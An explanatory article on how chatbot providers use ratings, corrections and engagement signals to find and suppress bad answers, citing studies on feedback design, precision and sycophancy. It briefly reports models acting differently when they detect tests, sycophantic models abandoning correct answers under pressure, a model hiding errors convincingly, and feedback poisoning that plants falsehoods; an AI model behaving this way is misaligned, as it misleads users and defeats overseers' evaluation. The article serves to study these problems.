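# How user feedback and engagement signals are used to find and suppress bad answers from deployed language models

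## How a user's reaction can change what a chatbot says

Companies that run chatbots, AI search summaries and coding assistants learn about some of their systems' mistakes from users. These systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Users press a rating button, type a correction, rephrase their request, give up, or post a screenshot to mock the answer. The companies record many of these reactions and use them to find *bad answers*, which are false, unsupported, harmful or unresponsive to the request, and to stop them from recurring. An answer that a user dislikes is not necessarily bad, which causes much of the difficulty in this work.

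In an invented example, a traveller on a small island asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves on Sunday. The chatbot says 19:40, but the ferry leaves at 18:10. The traveller misses it, presses the thumbs-down button and types that there is no 19:40 boat and that he now needs a hotel. The provider's work then has five steps: collect, detect, suppress, retrain and verify.

The provider's servers collect the click, the complaint and the conversation around them. Most failures go unreported. If a chatbot gives travellers the wrong time for the last boat, for example, some may take an earlier one and never notice the error, while others may miss the last boat and never open the chat again.

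To detect the failure, a human reviewer or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades or compares answers) has to read the exchange and decide whether the chatbot or the traveller was wrong. One complaint about one boat proves little, but forty complaints about invented opening or departure times for buses, clinics and museums suggest that the chatbot gives times without looking them up.

*Suppression* is any change that makes a known bad answer less likely to appear. Engineers can act quickly without changing the model by blocking the answer to that one query, or by using the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to tell it to consult the operator's page first. Retraining is slower but can affect more answers. Engineers turn the complaints into training examples and adjust the model itself, hoping it will also stop inventing times for places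 nobody has complained about yet.

The developers then check whether the fix worked. They can ask the new version the ferry question in many wordings and run it on a *user-flagged set*, a test set built from conversations that users reported as containing errors. They can also sample *production traffic*, the real conversations users have with the deployed system, and measure the *response-level error rate*, the share of answers with at least one factual error. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence, because travellers may have stopped asking about ferries.

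### Why the model was wrong and the tests missed it

A language model begins its training by predicting the next word in existing text. With enough text, it picks up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. The departure time of one boat has no such pattern and may appear on only one page, so it is harder to learn. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns users in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that the most likely next words may not be the most accurate ones.

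In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on how often a language model fresh from next-word training produces false statements. Any model that can write statements can also be used to classify them as valid or false, by checking whether it gives each one a high or a low probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, and no classifier can tell true from false for facts that follow no pattern and that it has not seen. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training stages remove many of these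 errors.

User feedback and engagement signals don't remove all bad answers, and Kalai and colleagues put part of the blame on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score, even though a wrong ferry time, for example, would do a traveller more harm than no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy. If a test instead deducts *L* points for an error, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty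 of three points.

Providers test each model before release but still miss some faults. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons. Test writers have to think of a failure before they can test for it, and they tend to focus on situations where failures have occurred before. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in them. GPT-5.2 labelled almost all items from conventional test sets as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. To address these problems, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Forecasts made this way missed the later rate of misbehaviour by a median factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for planning. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that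 rate would still reach users 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily.

Many tests ask each question only once, without challenging the reply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four different sets of instructions. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test. On a second test, in which the questioner kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 82% correct, the version without special instructions with 60%, and the version told to agree with the user with 9%. This is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests, and it did not show up on the first test. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes a similar weakness in three Chinese models, which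 switched from correct answers to wrong or uncertain ones when the user stated a false belief. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that an average score can also hide other failures, such as those that mainly affect novices or minority groups.

Users can help a model correct its answers because they have information that it lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this on 1,000 real exchanges in which a user had objected to an answer. Models revised the answers with and without seeing the objection. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, while a small one resolved 53% and 26%. In the cases where only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small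 one. These percentages deserve some caution because another model decided whether a problem was resolved, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Still, a provider that relies on an LLM judge to check revised answers risks rejecting the good ones.

### True, liked and used

User reactions mix up whether an answer is true, whether the user liked it, and whether the user kept using the product. In the ferry example, the chatbot tells one traveller at noon that the ferry leaves at 19:40. The answer is false, but she likes it, thanks the chatbot and stays another half hour to plan dinner with it. The chatbot tells another traveller that it cannot confirm Sunday times and should not be relied on for them, and it links to the operator's page. He gives a thumbs-down, closes the app and catches the 18:10. If the provider looks only at ratings and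 time spent in the app, it will conclude that the first answer was better.

An experiment supports such a split. Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of their four versions. Participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions, and also gave it lower ratings for respect and trust. The number of exchanges per discussion hardly differed (3.57 against 3.38), so counting messages would not have revealed the lower satisfaction. However, the instructions changed the tone as well as the content, so people may have disliked how the chatbot disagreed more than the disagreement itself. The participants were also paid to do a set task, so the experiment can't show whether they would have come back the next day.

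Declining to answer can also displease users. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) treats satisfaction and perceived accuracy as separate judgements, and suggests that users may prefer a concrete answer even when they recognise it could be wrong. If so, rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like may not stop it from guessing.

Users often cannot tell whether an answer is correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked responses from real conversations and found at least one error in nine of the 12 that contained factual claims. In two instances, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Users' knowledge and convictions made a large difference. An expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up, while a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines took the correct replies for propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows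 that users' complaints can be either informed or mistaken.

Users' approval still matters, because a correct answer does no good if nobody accepts it. For this reason, *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a system inside electronic health records, uses clinicians' acceptance of each answer as its target.

### Signals, logs, rewards and experiments

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or an error report. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement that the provider infers from what the user writes or does next, such as a correction, a retry or an edit. An *engagement signal* measures use, such as clicks, time spent, conversation length or return visits. Explicit feedback is the easiest to interpret but by far the scarcest. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant run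 by the Chinese company Tencent and found 65 dislikes (0.16%) and 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a question. The more plentiful signals need more interpretation. A user who shares an answer may admire it or be making fun of it, and a long conversation may reflect interest or repeated attempts at the same request. Even a clear complaint may concern only one person's wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected user complaints, and a model classified 48% of them as containing a lesson that applies to everyone who asks the same question.

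Providers log much more than the click. OpenAI's policy covers users' prompts and uploads, the time of each request, the features they use, the actions they take and when they submit feedback. When a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the feedback, and may train models on it. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. If a user has switched off activity saving, a feedback report also includes the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google's human reviewers assess whether a response was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Outsiders rarely see this material because conversations are private,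 and the best evidence about failures in real use often stays with the providers, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

Reinforcement learning is the training method that uses such data most directly. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists several of its components, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and says that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. To take invented numbers, suppose the false "19:40" scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for liking, while the cautious reply with the link scores 0.8 and 0.4. If correctness counts for 70% of the reward and liking for 30%, the cautious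 reply gets 0.68 and the false answer 0.27. If the weights are swapped, the false answer gets 0.63 and the cautious reply 0.52. The update also affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with ferries, because it strengthens whatever general habit produced the higher-scoring reply.

An *A/B test* gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions, not the users. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a full release, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These all measure how much people like or use a model, so a test can favour a worse model, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

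*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a failure detector works. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are bad, and recall is the share of all bad answers that the detector flags. If 50 of 1,000 answers are bad and the detector flags 60, of which 30 really are bad, its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would still be right for 95% of the answers. When precision is low, reviewers waste time on false alarms and engineers may "repair" good answers. Low recall means that many bad answers stay in place.

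Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether a user had reacted well or badly to an answer, which tests whether the user liked the answer rather than whether it was true. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 61.5% of the answers with a bad reaction and 89.1% of those with a good one. The test held equal numbers of both, so about 85% of the answers it flagged as disliked had drawn a bad reaction. If only one answer in 20 drew a bad reaction, that figure would fall to about 23%, because good reactions would be far more common. Even a correctly predicted bad reaction does not always indicate a fault in the answer, since users often respond angrily when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains scoring models on real conversations, used a second model to review the complaints and correct about 572 such cases.

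## Thumbs ratings and error reports

Most large chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. The buttons are easy to build and seem easy to interpret, so they are an obvious place to look for bad answers. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, as of about March 2025, for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Thirty-two of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, gave users some way to comment on the AI. The other eight, including Yelp's assistant and Walmart's customer service chatbot, did not.

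### From the click to the report

In a typical product, the user presses a thumbs icon and a form opens with a list of common complaints and a box for free text. Frik and colleagues found that the lists always covered answer quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. Nearly all products invited negative feedback, but some did not invite positive feedback or asked for less detail about it.

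Free text often makes a report usable. CloudBees, which sells tools to software teams, asks users in *Provide feedback on AI Assistant* to describe what went wrong, what they expected, what happened instead and any error messages they saw. An engineer learns from a bare thumbs-down only that something displeased the user. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023), *Learning new skills after deployment*, in which models learned best from a combination of several kinds of feedback. The researchers had collected simple ratings, free text and specific reasons for the failure.

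Some companies, including Anthropic, store the whole conversation when a user rates an answer. Users rarely learn this when they rate. Most of the products gave no indication of what data would accompany the feedback, who would read it, or whether it would change answers for everyone or only for that user. Some had a disclaimer, but it usually appeared only after the user clicked a thumb, and by then the product had sometimes already sent the vote.

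### The eBay study

Frik and colleagues did their research with eBay, an online marketplace with several AI features. After the inspection, they asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, to grade the feedback tools of 12 products. Each employee graded three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find and how clear the wording was.

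Many of the problems they found affect which bad answers a company hears about. Some products showed the button only when the user hovered over the answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. Some had a feedback form on their website but none in the mobile version, so complaints from those products would come mostly from people at a computer. Categories such as "overactive refusal", "text rendering" and "Being lazy" could also be hard to understand, and even the eBay employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". A user who files a false answer under "irrelevant" may send it to people working on a different problem. Some forms accepted only one category, although an answer can be both false and offensive.

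The researchers then designed a prototype with thumbs next to the AI's output, eight optional categories, a text box, and a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback. They tested it in one-hour video interviews with 13 American eBay users aged 36 to 70. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as an inaccurate or biased response, and showed the interviewer how they would report it.

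All participants noticed the thumbs when they appeared below the output. Most also liked the categories, partly because they thought these would help eBay send complaints to the right people. But when a feature produced both text and product listings, participants disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the thumbs referred to the listings, and others thought they referred to the entire response or the whole feature. eBay therefore can't tell from a thumbs-down on such a response which part was bad.

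Participants in a study by Frik and colleagues readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. When they imagined a more serious problem, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or reach customer support, because they saw the thumbs as only a vote. If real users do the same, thumbs-down counts will understate how often the most harmful answers occur. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the thumbs. They also advise against labelling the thumbs "Helpful" and "Not helpful", since those words may discourage users from reporting other faults, such as bias.

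The study is better evidence of what confuses people than of whether the new form works. Thirteen people reported imaginary problems in a mock-up, and nobody measured whether the form brings in more reports, or more accurate ones, from real shoppers. eBay funded the work and employed two of the four authors, although the other two ran the user tests. The company plans to base its own feedback surveys on a version of the prototype, which would allow a proper test.

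### Who rates, and how

Providers publish little about how often people use the buttons. The clearest figure comes from Tencent's assistant, where Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions. Even at much lower rates, a large service would receive many ratings. ChatGPT users were sending more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, so one thumbs-down per 10,000 messages would come to more than 1.8 million a week. Selection bias is a greater problem than the number of ratings, because the people who rate, and the answers they rate, differ from the rest.

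Some users don't know they can rate answers. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback buttons. Of the 78 who gave a reason for not submitting feedback, 27 were unaware of the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, and seven were unsure how to do it. Only one was dissatisfied with the answers but didn't believe feedback would help. Their lack of feedback is therefore weak evidence of whether ChatGPT had answered them well.

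The balance between praise and complaint depends on how the company collects feedback. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, let participants like or dislike the suggestions they received. Among the 110 who rated at least one, the average share of likes was about 87%. Comments made within conversations can be mostly negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) analysed 148,715 longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them and satisfaction in 5,447. The tasks and users also differed between the two studies, so the collection method alone can't explain the gap. Still, a company that reported "87% positive" would need to say who could give ratings and what they were rating.

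*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on both direct feedback from users and a language model's labels. The model inferred from the user's next message whether each exchange had gone well, and labelled it good, bad or unknown, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. In a passage that National Review quotes, the researchers report that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, score higher than other messages on both measures.

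The agreement is reassuring if the aim is to learn which uses please people. It helps less with finding errors, because someone who asks for a fact often can't check the reply. The inferred labels are also uncertain. Human annotators labelled 149 conversations to test the classifier, and Thoughtful Technologist notes that they hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

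### How much a thumbs-down reveals

To see how low rating rates and false alarms combine, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong (all numbers here are invented). Users press thumbs-down on 2% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones, perhaps because they dislike the tone or hoped for a different answer.

The 50,000 wrong answers then receive 1,000 thumbs-down, and the 950,000 right answers receive 4,750. Only 1,000 of the 5,750 flagged answers are wrong, so precision is about 17%. Recall is 2%, because users did not flag the other 49,000 wrong answers. Users are four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but most flagged answers are right because right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

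The flagged answers are still worth reading. A reviewer would find about 288 errors in 5,750 random answers, compared with 1,000 in the same number of flagged answers. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore make examples of failure much easier to find, but they are no use for estimating how many failures there are.

The 2% is an average, and the rate probably varies widely between errors. Suppose users can recognise 10,000 of the wrong answers as wrong, because the code crashes or the chatbot misspells their home town, and reject 8% of them. The other 40,000 look right, so users reject them at the same 0.5% rate as right answers. That still makes 1,000 thumbs-down, 800 from the first group and 200 from the second, but the ratings don't help distinguish the second group from right answers.

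Users might stop reporting a chatbot's errors either because engineers have fixed all the ones users can recognise, or because engineers have fixed nothing but the model has learned to phrase its mistakes so convincingly that nobody recognises them.

| Invented case | Wrong answers | Thumbs-down on wrong answers | Thumbs-down on right answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users recognise a fifth of the errors | 50,000 | 1,000 | 4,750 | 17% | 2% |
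| Engineers repair the recognisable errors | 40,000 | 200 | 4,800 | 4% | 0.5% |
| The model hides all its errors better | 50,000 | 250 | 4,750 | 5% | 0.5% |

Complaints fall from 5,750 to 5,000 in both cases, so the company would see the same 13% improvement on its dashboard whether it had removed a fifth of the errors or none. Precision also drops in both cases to the share of all answers that are wrong, so a reviewer would find errors just as often by reading answers at random.

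Reviewing a random sample of answers also lets the company estimate the overall error rate, which it cannot do from thumbs ratings. If reviewers check 2,000 random answers and the true error rate is 5%, their estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of it. This works only if the reviewers can recognise errors that users missed, which may require an expert or checking the sources.

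### Rating too early

Even a user who can judge an answer may rate it too soon. For example, a traveller might give a thumbs-up at noon when a chatbot says there is a ferry at 19:40, then find out that evening that there isn't one. By then the company has already recorded the positive rating.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, report an experiment in which early ratings favored the worse result. They had 297 people in the United States each write two professional briefs with the help of GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

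For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave 153 participants an assistant with planning panels. These participants had to specify their message, reader and goal, and then choose arguments and a structure, before the assistant drafted anything. The other 144 used the same chat window and text editor without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

An LLM judge scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including the quality of the argument and the feasibility of the proposal. The researchers had removed headings and other formatting so that layout would not affect the scores. First briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher after adjustment for differences between the participants. This was a small effect, equal to 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The same people still had an advantage of 0.21 on the second brief, which they wrote without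 the panels.

Participants rated the assistant right after the first brief. Those with the panels gave it 4.40 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.77 in the other group. They also felt less in control (3.78 versus 4.09 out of 5) and reported more mental effort (4.71 versus 3.96 on a 10-point scale). A company choosing between the two assistants on these ratings would have dropped the one with the panels, even though it led to better briefs.

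Some of the benefit appeared only in a test three days later, when 65% of the panel group could name the topic of their first brief, against 46% of the others. Only 159 people returned for this test, and the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of remembering were somewhere between 1.2 and 21 times as high with the panels.

The lower ratings were not necessarily a mistake. People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief and the others about 16, and someone might reasonably decide that a slightly better brief isn't worth the extra time. Participants also rated the assistant as a whole, whereas people using a thumbs button rate a single answer. The evidence on quality depends largely on the LLM judge, whose scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. On the 107 briefs in that comparison, the human raters gave the panel group a bigger advantage on the first brief than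 the judge did (0.44 points against 0.07). But they read the briefs with their original formatting, and the panel group had used more headings.

In the study of gratitude writing, likes also tracked participants' experience more closely than the outcome. *Supporting Without Taking Over* found that participants who liked more of the suggestions reported a better experience, with a rank correlation of 0.33, but it found no significant link between likes and changes in well-being. An assistant that people like less is not necessarily better for them, though. Naveed and Fain also tested their four chatbot versions on a writing task, and drafts improved with all of them. The average gain ranged from 0.24 points out of 5 with the most flattering version to 0.34 with the version that put accuracy first, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions.

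A company could reduce the timing problem by asking again once the user has had time to act on the answer, or by letting users change their rating. Frik and colleagues found that current designs often gave users no way to edit or withdraw feedback, and their own prototype allowed only six seconds to do so. They recommend disabling the thumbs after the user has submitted a rating, because participants were confused about what a second click would do. That makes the form clearer, but it would also stop the traveller from correcting his thumbs-up after missing the ferry.

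### Stars and searches on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports that explicit ratings can make poor training data. It studied the system that translated eBay product titles for shoppers. Like chatbot developers, eBay could learn from both ratings and behaviour.

Shoppers could give a translated title between one and five stars. The researchers used these ratings as a reward signal, but the system did not improve significantly. After analysing the ratings, they concluded that the stars were too unreliable to learn from. A shopper who gives one star may dislike the product or its price rather than the translation.

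The researchers had more success with searches. When a shopper searched in one language and then clicked on a product listed in another, the search words were a clue to how the title should read in the shopper's language. The shopper wasn't trying to judge the translation, but had a good reason to type the right words. The researchers rewarded translations that contained those words, and the system improved on both the search task and standard measures of translation quality.

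Behaviour isn't always the better signal, though. The searches worked because they contained words that belonged in a correct translation. A click on a chatbot's answer contains no such correction, and a user who acts on a false ferry time behaves just like one who acts on a true one. Stars may also be an especially poor rating format. When Frik and colleagues showed eBay users a five-star scale eight years later, participants found it unclear what they were supposed to rate, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

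### False and hostile ratings

Some users rate dishonestly, which the discussion so far has ignored. Because so few people rate at all, a small group can have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 people read a correct answer about a vaccine and 0.5% of them press thumbs-down, as in the invented example above, producing 50 complaints. If 200 people who oppose vaccination add their own, the total rises to 250, and the answer looks five times as bad.

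In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how a chatbot could learn from both well-meaning and malicious users. In their test, SafetyMix, a model has to learn to tell safe language from toxic language while some of the users teaching it are trolls. They compared methods that look for suspicious examples one at a time with methods that judge each user by everything that user has contributed. Trolls tend to supply many false labels, though any one of them looks like an honest mistake. Judging whole users worked best in a variety of settings, and the results were similar on conversations from a deployed chatbot.

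Comparing users' ratings to identify trolls works better for toxic language than for disputed facts, since most people can recognise an insult. An expert who keeps reporting errors that nobody else has noticed may look like a troll, and a provider that discards those reports loses some of its most useful feedback. The method also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Frik and colleagues tested a switch that let people send feedback without their user ID, and most participants cared little about it. Offering such a switch weakens a company's protection against trolls. If the company instead removes identities later, as Anthropic does before it uses feedback, it can first look for suspicious accounts.

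Planted feedback can do more damage than distorting rating counts. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that a single user's feedback could insert false knowledge into a model trained on it, and that the model then repeated the falsehood to other users.

The main defence against misleading ratings is to treat a rating as a reason to review an answer, not as proof of what the answer should have been. Before an exchange enters the training data, a reviewer can check its factual claims against an independent source. Answers with a thumbs-up need this check as much as those with a thumbs-down, because users tend to favour flattery, and a falsehood they like could enter the training data as a good example. The company can also limit how much any one account contributes, wait until unconnected users report the same fault, and compare the retrained model with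 the old one on facts that should not have changed.

These checks take time and can delay genuine corrections. If only one traveller has reported the wrong ferry time, a rule that requires several independent reports would leave the false answer in place until more people had missed the ferry and reported it. A reviewer can confirm the error after the first report by checking the timetable. The company can then block the answer immediately and add the question to a user-flagged set, without training on the traveller's rating.

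## Corrections, complaints and mockery in the next message

Users who never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons often react to a bad answer in their next message. The traveller who asked about the last Sunday ferry might type "No, the board at the harbour has 18:10". The company learns more from this than from a thumbs-down, because the message identifies the disputed part and gives a replacement that a reviewer can check. It also takes the traveller no extra effort, since he has to type something anyway to get a better answer. The message counts as implicit feedback because he wants the right time and isn't trying to grade the chatbot.

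To recognise such feedback, a detector has to compare the message with the answer before it. "When does the last ferry leave on Sunday?" is an ordinary question at the start of a conversation, but if a user repeats it right after an answer, there was probably something wrong with that answer.

### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such reactions into five categories. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Excluding non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

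| Category | Invented example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I'm asking about the last ferry on Sunday." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure that's the winter timetable?" | 24 |
| Correction | "No, the last one is at 18:10." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

Corrections are the most useful messages for repairing an answer because they show what should change, but they made up less than a fifth of the 101 cases. Repeated requests and clarification questions made up 61 of them and need more interpretation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a clarification question as a sign that the answer was on the right track but incomplete. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses both repeated requests and clarification questions to measure how difficult people find a conversation. Users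 can react the same way to a correct but confusing answer as to a false one.

Negative reactions outnumbered praise by ten to one, but this doesn't mean most answers were bad. The researchers point out that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical benefit.

The frequencies may also differ in everyday use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which uses the same collection, describes the chats as evaluation sessions from 2023 in which people probed and compared models. Someone testing a chatbot may object more readily than someone planning a trip. Dropping the offensive conversations probably also removed some of the angriest feedback.

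### From conversation to flagged complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to look for user feedback in a collection of a million conversations. Their program first dropped every conversation in which the user wrote nothing after the first answer, which removed about two-thirds of the collection.

The program then gives the model a conversation and a description of the five categories, and asks it to copy out any words that contain feedback and name the category. For the ferry conversation, the model should copy "No, the board at the harbour has 18:10" and label it a correction. Finally, a script checks that the copied words occur in one of the user's messages and that the category is one of the five, and discards the result if either check fails. This catches feedback that the model made up, but not an ordinary question that it mislabelled as a complaint.

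The 2024 detector does not filter out personal preferences. If the traveller gets a correct answer about ferries and replies "No, I wanted a bus", the detector may count the reply against the answer. In their 2026 paper, the same researchers used a model to separate personal complaints from those that apply to everyone. A provider looking for bad answers can ignore the personal complaints, or use them only to adapt answers to the person who complained.

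The researchers tested the detector against 101 cases they had marked by hand. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched a marked case, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. It assigned the right category to only 38 of those 58, and it never used the category for complaints without correction.

Many of the false alarms were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labelled this a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new request. People also disagree about such cases, but when a second person annotated some of the conversations, the two annotators agreed fairly well on what was feedback, with a kappa of 0.65, and chose the same category for 79% of the cases that both had found. Their agreement was far better than the near-chance agreement on whether ChatGPT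 exchanges had gone well, perhaps because recognising a complaint is easier than guessing whether someone is satisfied.

The detector flagged 173,859 examples as feedback across the whole collection. If its precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 of them were real. Current models would probably detect feedback better than Mixtral, which is several generations old.

### Scoring a whole conversation

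A user may correct a chatbot twice and still leave happy, so some tools estimate satisfaction with the whole conversation. One is SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model reads conversations already labeled satisfied or dissatisfied and writes a list of criteria for each label. The list for dissatisfaction might include "the user repeats a request that the assistant has already answered".

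The model then checks new conversations against both lists. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) reproduces a prompt for this step that requires the model to give the numbers of the criteria that apply, a verdict, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. In *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), the final score, from -100 to 100, is the satisfaction score minus the dissatisfaction score. Because the criteria are in plain language, an engineer can see why a conversation scored badly and judge whether the reason makes sense.

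*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR against its own method on three public collections of dialogues. SPUR did poorly, scoring between 32.1 and 67.1 out of 100 depending on the collection and measure. It normally distinguishes only satisfied from dissatisfied users, but these collections also had a neutral label, so the researchers counted SPUR scores near zero as neutral. The results may understate how well SPUR does at its intended task, because the third category makes the task harder and the researchers were promoting a rival method.

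### Friction in 249,834 Claude conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied how conversations go wrong and what users do about it. The Stanford researchers analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from 25 April to 9 May 2026 without reading them. Anthropic ran the researchers' questions through Clio, its tool for studying usage without exposing individual conversations, and gave them statistics on groups of similar conversations.

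The researchers used a language model to look for *friction*, which they define as anything in the conversation that impedes or slows the user's progress towards a goal. The model found friction in 49.7% of conversations. This is not an error rate, because friction includes vague requests and rounds of clarification, and a false answer may cause no friction if the user believes it.

Users alone caused 19.4% of the friction, nearly always by leaving out something the model needed to know. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what was asked (28.5%) or invented information (8.3%). In the remaining 42.0%, both contributed, typically when a user made a vague request and the model guessed wrong. Invented information was thus the main source of friction in about 4% of all conversations, not counting inventions that nobody noticed. The large share of joint failures also matters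 for suppression. Correcting a timetable won't help if the traveller hasn't said which island he is on, but teaching the model to ask might.

Users tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half, they made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material. In 22.3%, they reworded or repeated the request. The outcome counted as productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases, asking for something simpler in 80.3% and correcting a factual error in 76.8%. Rewording the request was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and trying again after removing an image was unproductive in 40.4%.

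These figures do not prove that challenging a model works better than rewording a request, because users who challenge its reasoning may know more about the subject or have easier problems. A productive outcome also isn't necessarily a correct answer, since a model that changes a correct answer to match a mistaken user's view may appear to have refined its reply.

The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. For each of their questions, the researchers labelled ten conversations from the WildChat collection and compared their labels with the classifier's. The labels initially matched 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched, but they used the same conversations, so the perfect score doesn't show how the classifier performs on new ones. A further check on 10,000 conversations measured how evenly the labels were spread across the categories,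 not whether they were correct.

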